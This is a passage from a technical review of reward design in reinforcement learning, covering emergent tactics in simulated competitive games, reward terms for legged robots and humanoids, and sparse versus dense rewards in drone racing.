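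The results again show that a single rating may not capture skill in a contest. Among three of the teams that Liu and colleagues used as test opponents, A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ratings ranked B first and predicted that it would beat A. The evolution of the reward weights relied on the same kind of rating, so it may have favoured agents that did well only against the rest of their population.

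### Hide-and-seek

In the same year, OpenAI went back to a reward that gives agents almost no guidance. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in an area with random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. The agents are again simple round bodies that can move and turn without having to balance. They can also grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

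A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. At each later step, the hiders get 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. The reward is dense because it arrives at every step after the first 96, but it has no term for touching a box or a ramp.

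The two teams went through six strategies, each a response to the one before.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Jumping into the shelter from a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
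| Riding a box to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it is off the ground. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box, keeps hold of it and rides it to the shelter.

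In another version, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. While the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

Hide-and-seek supports a more limited claim than OpenAI's 2017 argument that competition can produce complex behaviour in a simple environment. With one agent on each side, seven boxes of fixed shape, and random walls and starting positions, all six strategies appeared. When the researchers removed the walls, only two appeared, and the hiders used boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters. Varying the team sizes and the number and shape of the boxes raised the total to four, still without walls. The amount of data in each update was the same throughout, so a larger run might have produced more strategies. At this scale, though,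 competition led agents to use tools only when the surroundings also varied.

Training also required a very large amount of experience. In a separate measurement, the standard model took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy. Runs with a quarter of the usual batch size or less never converged.

### Is an opponent better than curiosity?

Intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring, also avoids the need for a detailed reward. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with a simple form that counts the states an agent has visited and gives larger rewards for rarer ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved around the room and pushed boxes a lot. When it also covered their rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the boxes moved much less, because so many states were possible that an agent could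 find new ones without doing anything interesting. A designer would therefore have to choose which parts of the world are worth exploring, which hide-and-seek does not require.

Box movement is a rough measure, so the team also trained the agents further on five new tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than curious agents and agents that started from scratch on three tasks, which involved memory, navigation or placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at keeping count of hidden objects. On the remaining task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

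That last result is surprising, because hiders spend much of their training building shelters. Agents from the running-and-chasing phase, before any use of tools, also did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later phases. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills learned through competition are tied to the game and hard to reuse.

### Humanoid football in three stages

Neither of these games required an agent to learn to walk, but DeepMind's next football players were humanoids that had to, with 56 joint movements to control. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) kept the two-a-side format but let players collide, fall and get up. The true reward was still winning, which the team said was too little to learn from because goals are rare, depend heavily on luck and give no information about how to play. Training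 had three stages.

1. The researchers recorded about 1 hour and 45 minutes of people playing football in scripted scenes. They cut the recordings into snippets of 4 to 8 seconds and trained a separate policy to imitate each one. They then combined these policies into a single controller that receives 60 numbers, called a motor intention, and turns them into human-like movement. This controller stayed fixed from then on.
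2. New policies learned four drills by choosing motor intentions: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. Each drill had its own shaping rewards. The researchers then trained a copy of each policy that could not observe the drill's target, so that it had a general habit of dribbling, for example, without a set destination.
3. Populations of 16 players learned the full game by playing one another. Their reward combined goals with the same two dense terms as in 2019, and population-based training again set the weights.

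The controller from the first stage is a motion prior, which means knowledge of natural movement that designers build into a policy before or during training. The drills supplied further guidance in the third stage, where training maximised

J − λ·KL(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄)

Here J is the return, π is the player's policy, μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill policies, and the β weights add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises a player for behaving unlike the mixture. With equal weights, a player that copies one drill policy exactly has a divergence of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, even if it behaves nothing like the other three. A player can therefore run like the follow policy and then switch to the shooting policy without a large penalty.

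After six hours of training, players recovered from 80% of their falls. During the first day they crowded around the ball, as the simpler players had, and they began to cooperate later. By the end of the six-week run, only one teammate was usually near the ball, about 6% of touches were passes, and roughly 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. In a test resembling the one from 2019, a player kicked towards its teammate's side 60% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

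Liu and colleagues then changed the guidance and trained three populations for each version.

| Guidance in the matches | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Drills and two dense rewards | The best players, with similar results in all three runs |
| Drills, with rewards only for goals | Players scored but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
| Two dense rewards, no drills | In two runs players rolled along the ground; in the third they ran, but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
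| Drills, two dense rewards and two rewards for teamwork | Good players, but worse than the first group |

Players received teamwork rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. These rewards did not clearly improve coordination, and the ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Passing and spreading out already emerged without them, so here competition was a better source of tactics than rewarding those tactics directly.

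The opposite was true for movement. All four versions kept the controller made from human recordings, but players trained without drills still rolled. The researchers' version of football has no rule against rolling, while in OpenAI's sumo a fall loses the match. A rule of the game can therefore guide posture much as a termination rule does.

### Football on small robots

DeepMind then had real robots, about half a metre tall with 20 joints, play a simplified game of one-against-one soccer. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024) trained the policy entirely in simulation and used no recordings of people.

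They first trained two policies. The first learned to score against an untrained opponent. It was rewarded for goals, forward speed and playing the ball, with additional terms meant to protect the robot from damage, and the episode ended if the robot fell. The second learned to get up, guided by a few target poses from the robot's existing hand-written routine for getting up. A new policy then learned the whole game by playing against earlier copies of itself. Early in training, an extra term kept its behavior close to that of the first two policies.

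On the real robot, the learned policy walked 181% faster than a hand-written controller, turned 302% faster, took 63% less time to get up and kicked the ball 34% faster. The robot also learned to anticipate the ball and block shots. These percentages compare learning with programming, but they do not isolate the contribution of self-play, because much of the basic movement came from the two earlier policies. The work shows that a real two-legged robot can learn a competitive sport without imitating people, as long as designers supply enough other guidance.

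### Boxing with recorded punches

Contact between full-sized humanoids is harder, because every punch can unbalance both fighters. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It first trained a policy in simulation to reproduce 46 recordings of professional boxers, totaling about 14 minutes.

A second network learned to produce the same movements from a code of 32 numbers. Yin and colleagues scale every code to length 1, so only its direction can vary. This prevents a boxing policy from sending an extreme code that the network never received in training. At each step, another network generates a natural next movement, and the boxing policy only adds a correction to it.

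The agent next practised against an opponent that just stood there. During this warm-up and the later matches, part of its reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's movements from the recorded ones. With C as the discriminator's output, the reward for style is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(C − 1)²)

which is 1 when a movement looks recorded (C = 1) and 0 when it clearly does not (C = −1).

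The agents fought each other only after this. Each boxer has two policies. PPO trains the first to beat the opponent, and the second imitates the first one's behaviour from throughout training. Opponents face a mixture of the two, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's random sampling of old opponents.

The reward for the matches is far from a simple win or loss.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Facing the opponent | 1.2 |
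| Moving towards the opponent | 0.5 |
| Punching fast and close to the opponent | 1.5 |
| Landing a clean hit | 50 |
| Taking a hit | −8 |
| Difference in the force of the blows | 0.3 |
| Knocking the opponent down, or being knocked down | ±0.3 |

A clean hit is worth about 167 times as much as the knockdown itself. With these weights, one boxer's gain is not always the other's loss. If both land equally hard punches at the same moment, each gets 50 − 8 = 42 points, so the reward encourages trading punches. Yin and colleagues argue that their method approaches an equilibrium in which neither boxer can do much better by changing strategy, but their argument does not strictly apply to this reward because it assumes that one boxer's gain is the other's loss.

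The next table compares the full system with versions that lack some part of it. The landing rate is the share of punches that connected against an opponent trained through simple self-play.

| Version | Full system's win rate against it | Landing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | – | 68.5% |
| Simple self-play, always against the latest opponent | 76.2% | 35.0% |
| No reward for style | 82.4% | 49.0% |
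| Fixed opponent instead of self-play | 84.5% | 23.1% |
| Warm-up only | 95.4% | 21.0% |
| Simple self-play without the warm-up | 98.5% | 5.0% |
| Self-play on the joints, without the motion codes | 100% | 14.2% |

Without self-play, extra training brought little benefit. The agent trained against a fixed opponent won only 45% of its bouts against the one that had stopped training after the warm-up. Removing the motion codes hurt performance more. Agents that controlled their joints directly lost every bout to the full system, were worse at staying upright and changed their motor forces about eight times as abruptly from one step to the next.

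Yin and colleagues describe the win rates as averages over 20 bouts, which could give only multiples of 5%, so the exact procedure is unclear. They did not test a version whose dense reward terms fade out during training, although OpenAI's kickers and wrestlers had done better that way. All the measurements come from simulation. The paper includes pictures of real robots boxing with the trained policy but does not report how well they fought.

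They describe slipping a punch and countering as tactics that emerged. The recordings already included punches, defensive moves and footwork, so the movements were not new. The agents had to learn from the contest when to use each one.

### Why the body needs more help than the tactics

Set side by side, the games show what researchers added to the reward for the contest as the bodies changed.

| Game | Body | Added guidance |
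|---|---|---|
| Sumo, 2017 | Humanoid with 17 joints | A dense reward that fades |
| Football, 2019 | Sphere with three controls | Two dense rewards with evolved weights |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | Round body that cannot fall | A penalty for leaving the area |
| Football, 2021 | Humanoid with 56 joint movements | Human recordings, drills and two dense rewards |
| Football, 2024 | Small robot with 20 joints | Two pre-trained skills, target poses and dense rewards |
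| Boxing, 2026 | Robot with 29 joints | Human recordings, a warm-up, dense rewards and a reward for style |

Tactics emerged in every row of the table, including passing, building shelters and timing a counter-punch, usually without a reward term specifically for them. Designers gave the agents more help with movement. The spheres could already move, and most of the later humanoids began their matches with movements they had learned elsewhere.

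One cause is that an opponent is useful only to an agent that already has some basic motor skill. A boxer that falls over in the first second loses to almost anyone, and it can't learn from the result which of its 29 joints to move differently. If it explores by randomly changing joint commands, it mostly just falls in another way. Randomly changing a motion code instead produces a different step or punch, and the punch may land. DeepMind's simulated snake had explored better for the same reason when random signals went to a trained controller instead of directly to its joints.

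A reward for winning also gives players little information about how to move. Rolling across the pitch is a poor way to play football, but it is easier to learn than running and it scores goals, so players settle on it. Better opponents should eventually beat players that roll, but a population where everyone rolls has none. Self-play then keeps the players evenly matched without ever forcing them out of the local optimum.

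The third cause is that a real robot wears out its motors if it jerks its joints as hard as a simulated wrestler can. Recordings and rewards for style discourage such movements. They also make the robots look more natural, which many designers want for its own sake.

None of this makes human recordings strictly necessary. OpenAI's humanoids learned to wrestle and DeepMind's small robots learned to play football without them, though both relied on other guidance at the start and had fewer joints than the boxers. The joint-level boxers' defeat shows that recordings help a great deal under one training set-up, but a slower schedule of dense rewards might have taught those boxers to fight as well.

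Rho and colleagues trained boxing humanoids with a two-level policy that could choose from skills shaped partly by a reward for variety. This put their approach between relying on recorded movements and controlling the joints directly.

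## Do simple rewards work for walking robots?

DeepMind's 2017 policies only had to work in a simulator. A policy for a real robot also has to protect the motors, keep the feet from slipping and avoid movements that work only because the simulator gets the physics slightly wrong. Most designers add reward terms to deal with these problems, so rewards for walking robots now have many more terms than DeepMind's. Some teams have tried to keep the reward generic, either by penalising energy use or by rewarding the robot only for reaching a goal.

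### What a working reward contains

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to keep walking and handling objects after a motor fails. The reward for walking has 17 terms. A second training stage adds six for the arm and the posture that supports it, and two more deal with faulty joints. That makes 25 different terms, compared with three for DeepMind's quadruped. The table groups the 17 walking terms by purpose.

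| Purpose | What the terms measure |
|---|---|
| Doing the task | Match with the commanded speed and turning rate |
| Keeping the body steady | Vertical speed, rocking, posture |
| Sparing the motors | Torque, joint speed, power |
| Avoiding jerky movement | Joint acceleration, changes in the motor commands, jerk in the target positions |
| Controlling the feet | Landing position, height in the air, contact force, movement during contact, slipping |
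| Avoiding collisions | Contact by other parts of the body |

Only two of these terms describe the task. The motor terms discourage high torque and power, which can overheat a motor or wear out a joint. The terms that discourage jerky movement are necessary because the policy sends new commands 50 times a second and could otherwise switch between extremes at every step. A simulated robot may still walk under such commands, but a real robot's joints respond with a delay, and the whole robot shakes.

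The foot terms penalise slipping and hard landings. Simulators only approximate friction and impacts, so a gait that relies on skidding may earn a high return in training but fail on a real floor. Some foot terms also prescribe a style of walking. If a foot swings 5 centimetres below its desired height, the penalty is 30 × 0.05² = 0.075, compared with a reward of at most 1 for matching the commanded speed. One of the two fault terms rewards the robot for moving the healthy foot opposite a damaged leg towards the middle of the body, so its limp is not fully emergent.

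Other teams use rewards with a similar number of terms. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. Seo and colleagues note that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but their own humanoids learned to walk on rough ground with fewer than ten. The same short list worked for two robots and three learning algorithms, so researchers may include some of the usual terms mostly out of habit.

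### Replacing gait terms with an energy penalty

Biologists have explained why horses change from one gait to another by the energy each gait uses at a given speed. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether the same principle could produce gaits in a robot. They trained the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, with the reward

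r = −20|v − v\*| − w² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v\*

Here v is forward speed, v\* is the target speed, w is sideways speed, ω is the turning rate, and P is mechanical power, the sum of torque times joint speed over 12 motors. The last term is a survival bonus.

Below the target speed, the first and last terms add up to 20v, so a robot gets nothing from them for standing still and 18 points per step, before penalties, for moving at 0.9 metres per second. The reward is close to DeepMind's capped reward for the humanoid, but it penalises power instead of squared motor commands. Early in training the A1 learned to stand still, which uses hardly any energy, but it then started to walk.

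The team trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same reward weights for all three. The table compares the energy these policies used per metre in simulation with that of a conventional controller with a hand-set order of footfalls.

| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Footfalls | Energy, learned | Energy, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | One foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
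| 0.9 m/s | Trot | Diagonal pairs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | All four at about the same time | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The lower energy use is unsurprising, since the conventional controller did not directly minimise energy. More importantly, three different gaits emerged even though the reward has no term for the feet. The real robot used the same footfalls as the simulated one, and at the highest speed it spent about half of each cycle in the air.

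Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, which adjusts speed for body size. It equals v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The robot's values were 0.059 for the walk, 0.316 for the trot and 1.11 for the bounce, close to the values of 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep. But the researchers chose the robot's three speeds, so this match is weaker evidence than the gaits themselves.

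The result depended on uneven terrain. The policies trained on ground with small random bumps, which replaced an earlier system's random pushes and its reward for lifting the feet. When the team used the same reward on flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. With sharper bumps and more varied friction and loads, the robot learned an irregular walk that could cross rocks and loose planks.

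The energy penalty was essential too. Without it, the robot tapped the ground rapidly with its feet, which could burn out real motors. Torque, joint speed and foot slip all fell during training with the penalty, although the reward had no separate terms for them. A single energy term could therefore have much of the same effect as several separate terms.

Some of the guidance came from outside the reward. An episode ended if the body tilted more than about 11 degrees forwards or backwards, and the policy could move the joints' target angles only about 9 degrees from the standing pose for the sideways hip joints and about 23 degrees for the others. These rules exclude many strange gaits before the reward has any effect.

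The method also failed when the team trained a single policy for all speeds. The policy learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted even at speeds where bouncing would have used less energy. To get all three gaits, the team had to train it to copy the three separate policies at first, then gradually remove this guidance.

### Taking hardware limits out of the reward

The energy penalty does not tell a policy how much torque a motor can safely produce. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, handle such limits separately. They trained the Go2, another four-legged robot, with the reward

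r = exp(−‖v − v\*‖²/0.25) + 0.5·exp(−(ω − ω\*)²/0.25) − λP

where v and v\* are now the actual and commanded velocities in the horizontal plane, and ω and ω\* are the turning rates. Here P adds up the absolute value of each motor's power, so absorbing energy costs as much as producing it. The weight λ rises gradually from 0 to 0.008, which gives the robot time to learn to walk before it has to save energy.

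Five limits apply to joint torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in the motor commands and body tilt. Exceeding one creates a probability that the episode ends, given by

δ = 0.25 × (excess ÷ typical largest excess in recent training)

with a maximum of 0.25. If a policy exceeds several limits, the largest δ counts. As an invented example, suppose a motor produces 24 newton-metres when the limit is 20, and the largest excess has recently been about 8. Then δ is 0.25 × 4/8 = 0.125. The training algorithm reduces the reward for that step by 12.5% and gives correspondingly less weight to all later rewards. An ordinary penalty subtracts a fixed number of points, but this one takes a share of everything the robot would have earned, so it costs a successful policy more.

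The policy also receives a 13 × 11 grid of surrounding terrain heights, spaced 8 centimetres apart. The robot trains on a grid of levels with stairs, platforms, slopes and rough ground. No rule sets how high the robot lifts its feet, how long they stay in the air or how many touch the ground.

The team removed or changed one part at a time to find out what each contributed. They also trained two baselines. The first uses a conventional reward based on the level-grid work of 2021, with a term for the time each foot spends in the air. The second is a 2024 method that also sets limits through termination but uses some of them to prescribe the gait on flat ground. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled, so lower is better. The team trained most versions with 12 seeds.

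| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Conventional reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| 2024 method | 3.23 | 1.10 | 0.9% |
| Gait rules added | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| No energy penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Limits as reward penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| No limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| No terrain map | 1.4 | – | 1.4% |

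The full method used 56% less energy than the conventional reward and broke limits 96% less often. This comparison somewhat favours the full method, because it was trained to improve both measures, while the conventional reward did not include the same limits. Terrain level is a fairer comparison because neither method optimised it directly, and the two methods scored about the same on it. Removing the gait terms therefore did not make the robot worse at crossing rough ground, though adding gait rules to the full method did make it worse.

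Without the energy penalty, the robot reached the hardest terrain in simulation by bounding, with all its feet off the ground for about a quarter of the time. In five attempts on a real Go2 at a course with platforms of 10 and 20 centimetres and a ramp down, the bounding policy never succeeded, while the full method succeeded four times. The researchers suspected that bounding tolerates only small errors in timing, so they delayed every command by 20 milliseconds in simulation. The error in speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second for the bounding policy, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for the full method. There were few real trials, and a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, so the tests do not show how well the robot would perform with only its own sensors.

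With the terrain map, the robot raised its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground, although no reward term specified this. Without the map, it held one leg out in front to feel for obstacles. That version also had no memory of earlier steps. Memory helped Cassie learn to climb stairs without a camera, but Kordos and colleagues did not test whether it would have helped their robot.

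The robot trained by Kordos and colleagues trotted at every speed, without the gait changes that Fu and colleagues found. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because they penalised power without dividing it by distance. Another possible cause is that they trained one policy for all speeds, which had also made the A1 lose one of its gaits.

### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Both energy-based methods reward the robot for keeping to a target speed. That suits walking but not jumping, because a robot has to speed up before a gap and inevitably slows down after landing. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead gave ANYmal a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to get there. The task reward is zero for the first five seconds. In the last second it is

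r = 1 / (1 + d²)

where d is the distance to the target in metres. A robot on the target gets 1, and one that is 2 metres away gets 0.2. How it got there makes no difference, so it can slow down, take a detour or use its knees.

Giving this reward only at the end of the episode makes it sparser, but lets the robot move less aggressively. Arriving after three seconds earns no more than arriving after five, so the robot can use the extra time to reduce its penalties for torque, joint acceleration, foot acceleration, collisions and abrupt commands. If the reward were given throughout the episode, the robot would lose points for every moment away from the target, so it would rush, and real robots can damage themselves by moving so aggressively.

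The researchers needed two more reward terms. To get training started, they rewarded movement towards the target, and removed this term once the task reward reached half its maximum. OpenAI faded out a similar dense reward in its wrestling games. The other term penalises standing still far from the target. The robot had learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint, because discounting made later penalties for walking count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 250 steps away counts for only 8% of its value.

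The team compared this method with rewards for speed and for continuous closeness to the target. They trained policies on one type of terrain at a time, with the same penalties, and recorded the hardest version of the terrain that each policy could cross in at least 95% of simulated trials.

| Terrain | Speed reward | Continuous closeness | Closeness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
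| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Obstacles to walk around, length | 0.35 m | Failed | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The robot did not learn to jump far across gaps while its reward favoured a constant speed. With the same body and terrain, it jumped eight times as far once the reward let it choose its own speed. To climb out of a deep pit, it put its front feet over the edge and pushed itself up with its back knees. The reward specifies neither movement, so both count as emergent, but they emerged only because the designers chose a reward that permitted them.

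The new reward also made a term for foot air time unnecessary, because the robot took long steps without it. Under a speed reward, the robot tends to take many small steps because they keep its body moving evenly, so designers have to add a term that rewards longer ones.

The real robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a 0.55-metre-high box, though climbing required a motion-capture system to track its position. Training was less stable than with the speed reward, and changing the random seed could make a run fail. Each successful policy learned to walk in only one direction relative to the robot's body, so the robot turned around instead of stepping backwards. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to an attractive local optimum.

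*Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) objects that rewards of this kind generally need a lot of shaping to produce smooth movement, and that researchers have used them mostly on nearly flat ground. The objection about shaping is reasonable, since only one of the full reward's eight terms defines the task. The objection about terrain is weaker, because these rewards have also been used on gaps and pits. The paper's solution is to add a motion prior based on recordings of animals.

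### Parkour on a humanoid

*Echo in the Steps* (2026) has one of the shorter rewards in recent robot parkour. A humanoid has to cross a row of raised platforms with little room for its feet. It trains with PPO, and the real robot sees the course only through its own depth camera.

The reward has four parts. The first rewards the robot for moving towards the last platform at a set speed, the second penalises energy use, abrupt commands and stepping on edges, and the third keeps the joints within their limits. The fourth is a motion prior that favours natural-looking movement. The reward does not specify how high or how long the robot should lift its feet. By contrast, *SWAP* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot for parkour, uses a motion prior and a dozen other terms, including ones for body height and foot air time.

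As in the 2017 experiments, what the robot learns depends partly on the rules for ending an episode. An episode ends if any part of the robot touches the ground below the platforms, or if the robot stays on the first platform for more than three seconds. The second rule removes the safe option of standing still, which had trapped the humanoid on the stepping stones and the walkers in front of wide gaps.

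This result supports only part of the 2017 claim. The platforms and a generic reward for progress determine where the robot has to go, but the motion prior gives it information about how to move, which DeepMind's humanoid did not have.

### A robot that would not roll

Training with a short reward can also fail to find a good gait. The robot in *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* is a copy of TARS, the block-shaped robot from the film *Interstellar*. It is about 25 centimetres tall and has four legs side by side that can change length. Before using any learning, the researchers worked out from the physics how it could walk on two pairs of legs or roll like a wheel with eight spokes. They designed the walk for 0.18 metres per second, while the real robot rolled at about 0.51, so a reward for forward speed should favour rolling.

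In simulation, a robot learned to walk on two legs from a reward for forward progress and an upright body, with a few penalties. The researchers then added a reward for spinning. The robot hopped like a frog, twisting as it went, when the reward for heading to the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for spinning did. It learned to roll only after the researchers locked its outer hip joints at 90 degrees, a position that already formed the wheel.

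Rolling requires a coordinated cycle of eight ground contacts, and part of the cycle is useless without the rest, so small changes to a walk are unlikely to produce a roll. The reward may have made rolling even harder to learn, because a bonus for staying upright discourages a gait that turns the body over, and the researchers do not mention removing that bonus. Rough terrain did not help, since it led to walking. The designers solved the problem by building knowledge of the gait into the body's starting shape instead of the reward.

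### Which terms terrain can replace

Uneven ground best replaced the reward terms for lifting the feet, because a robot that drags its feet trips. Random bumps also made the A1's gait sturdier without artificial pushes. Other terms became less necessary for different reasons. ANYmal no longer needed a reward for foot air time because the task reward had changed, and the A1's penalties on torque and slipping mattered less because penalizing energy use already discouraged much of the same behavior.

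Difficult terrain did not remove the need for an energy penalty. It can even favour wasteful movement, since the Go2 reached the most difficult terrain in simulation when it was not penalised for using energy. Obstacles discourage only behaviours that fail in the simulator, where motors usually don't overheat or wear out. Designers therefore have to account for damage in training, through either a reward term or a limit that can end the episode. Fu and colleagues note that designers can add penalties for hard impacts on very rough ground for this reason, although the irregular gait does not depend on them.

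It is less clear whether simple rewards are enough for careful foot placement. A misplaced foot can make the simulated robot fall, but the fall may come several steps later, which makes it hard to learn which step was wrong. *UniPoint* (2026), which trains humanoids on stepping stones, beams and gaps, therefore checks 21 points under each foot and penalises the robot immediately if part of the sole has no support. *LoComposition* worked without such a penalty, but its stairs, slopes and rough ground leave much more room for error than a narrow beam.

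## What happens when environment and reward are varied separately?

POET's controls kept the reward and changed the terrain, while OpenAI's test of its fading reward kept the opponents and changed the reward. Each test shows that one factor matters when the other is fixed, but researchers have to vary both in the same experiment to see how they combine. The closest example is a drone-racing experiment in which one reward worked better than the other on an open track but worse on a track with obstacles.

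### Why the best policy depends on both

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[R(s₁, s₀, a₀) + γR(s₂, s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₃, s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E is the average over many episodes, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and R is the reward function. The dynamics, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), give the probability of each next state and cover the body, the ground and any opponent. The ground affects which states an action leads to, and therefore which rewards the agent collects, even though the formula for R does not include it.

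In the table's invented example, three runners earn 1 point for each metre they cover within a time limit. A runner that falls into the gap earns no further points. In the last column, the ground is flat again, but every jump earns 3 extra points.

| Behaviour | Flat ground | Gap at 10 m | Flat ground, 3 points per jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs and never jumps | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Runs and jumps once, at 10 m | 98 | 98 | 101 |
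| Hops all the way, 40 jumps | 60 | 60 | 180 |

On flat ground, the best runner never jumps. With the same reward and a gap in the ground, the best runner jumps once, at the gap. A bonus for jumping also produces jumps, but the best runner then hops the whole way, because every jump earns the bonus, whether or not it is useful. A designer could fix this by rewarding only a jump at 10 metres, but the reward would then specify where to jump instead of leaving the runner to learn it.

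The line between environment and reward is also partly a convention. If the ground is flat but the episode ends when a foot touches the strip where the gap would be, the three runners get the same scores as with a real gap. Mathematically, ending an episode is part of the dynamics, but *DeepMimic* described it as a way of shaping the reward. Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour, as Ng and colleagues proved for rewards that differ only by a shaping term based on a potential.

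The best policy's jump therefore depends on both the reward and the ground, so it makes little sense to ask which one it comes from. The remaining practical questions are whether a real training run will find the jump and how much a person has to specify. A gap needs only a position and a width, while a reward for the same jump has to cover the take-off, the distance and the landing.

### Racing drones with two rewards

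Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small four-rotor drones to fly through a series of gates. They combined two kinds of reward with two ways of training, alone or against a rival that was also learning. They did this on two tracks, each with and without obstacles.

The dense reward pays a drone at every step for getting closer to the next gate. Drones that train against a rival also get a term for gaining ground on it. The sparse reward has these parts:

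| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate in the lead | 10 |
| Passing a gate behind the rival | 5 |
| Completing a lap in the lead | 50 |
| Touching something | −0.1 per step |
| Crashing out | −2 |

Commanding fast rotation also incurs a small penalty. Both tracks have six gate passes per lap, so a drone that leads throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points per lap before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30.

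In their introduction, Pasumarti and colleagues describe rewarding agents only for finishing a lap before the opponent. But their reward formula gives even the trailing drone 5 points at each gate. These points mark out the route but leave the drone free to choose its speed and its path between gates.

The next table shows the simulation results for drones that trained alone. Each row covers 50 runs of three laps, and a run succeeds if the drone completes all three.

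| Track | Reward | Lap time | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | Dense | 4.76 s | 0 | 100% |
| Figure of eight | Sparse | 5.29 s | 0 | 100% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | Dense | – | 175 | 0% |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | Sparse | 5.72 s | 12 | 98% |
| Complex | Dense | 5.68 s | 1 | 98% |
| Complex | Sparse | 6.42 s | 16 | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | Dense | – | 0 | 0% |
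| Complex with obstacles | Sparse | 10.08 s | 69 | 0% |

On the open tracks, drones trained with the dense reward had lap times 10–12% shorter than those trained with the sparse reward. With obstacles, drones trained with the dense reward never finished a lap, while the sparse reward still worked on the simpler track. A researcher who tested only open tracks would have concluded that the dense reward was better.

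Pasumarti and colleagues placed the obstacles so that a drone has to move away from the next gate before it can reach it. They blame the failure on the dense reward, which penalises moving away, but the drone regains the lost points when it flies back towards the gate. If the gate is 4 metres away and the drone first backs off by 1 metre, it loses 1 point and then gains 5, which leaves the same 4 points as a direct flight. The detour reduces the reward only through discounting and the extra time, so the best policy under the dense reward should also fly round the obstacle.

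A local optimum therefore explains the failure better. A drone loses points as soon as it turns away and regains them only if it completes the detour, which rarely happens early in training. On the complex track with obstacles, the drones never collided but finished no laps, which suggests that they stopped short, much as walkers trained directly on POET's environments froze in front of gaps.

DeepMind's quadruped did learn to get around walls with a dense reward for progress. It only had to step sideways, which earned no reward but lost very little. It also received a map of the terrain ahead, whereas the drones had to infer the locations of the fixed obstacles from their own position on the track. A dense reward that seriously hinders learning on one course can therefore be harmless on another.

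### What the rival added

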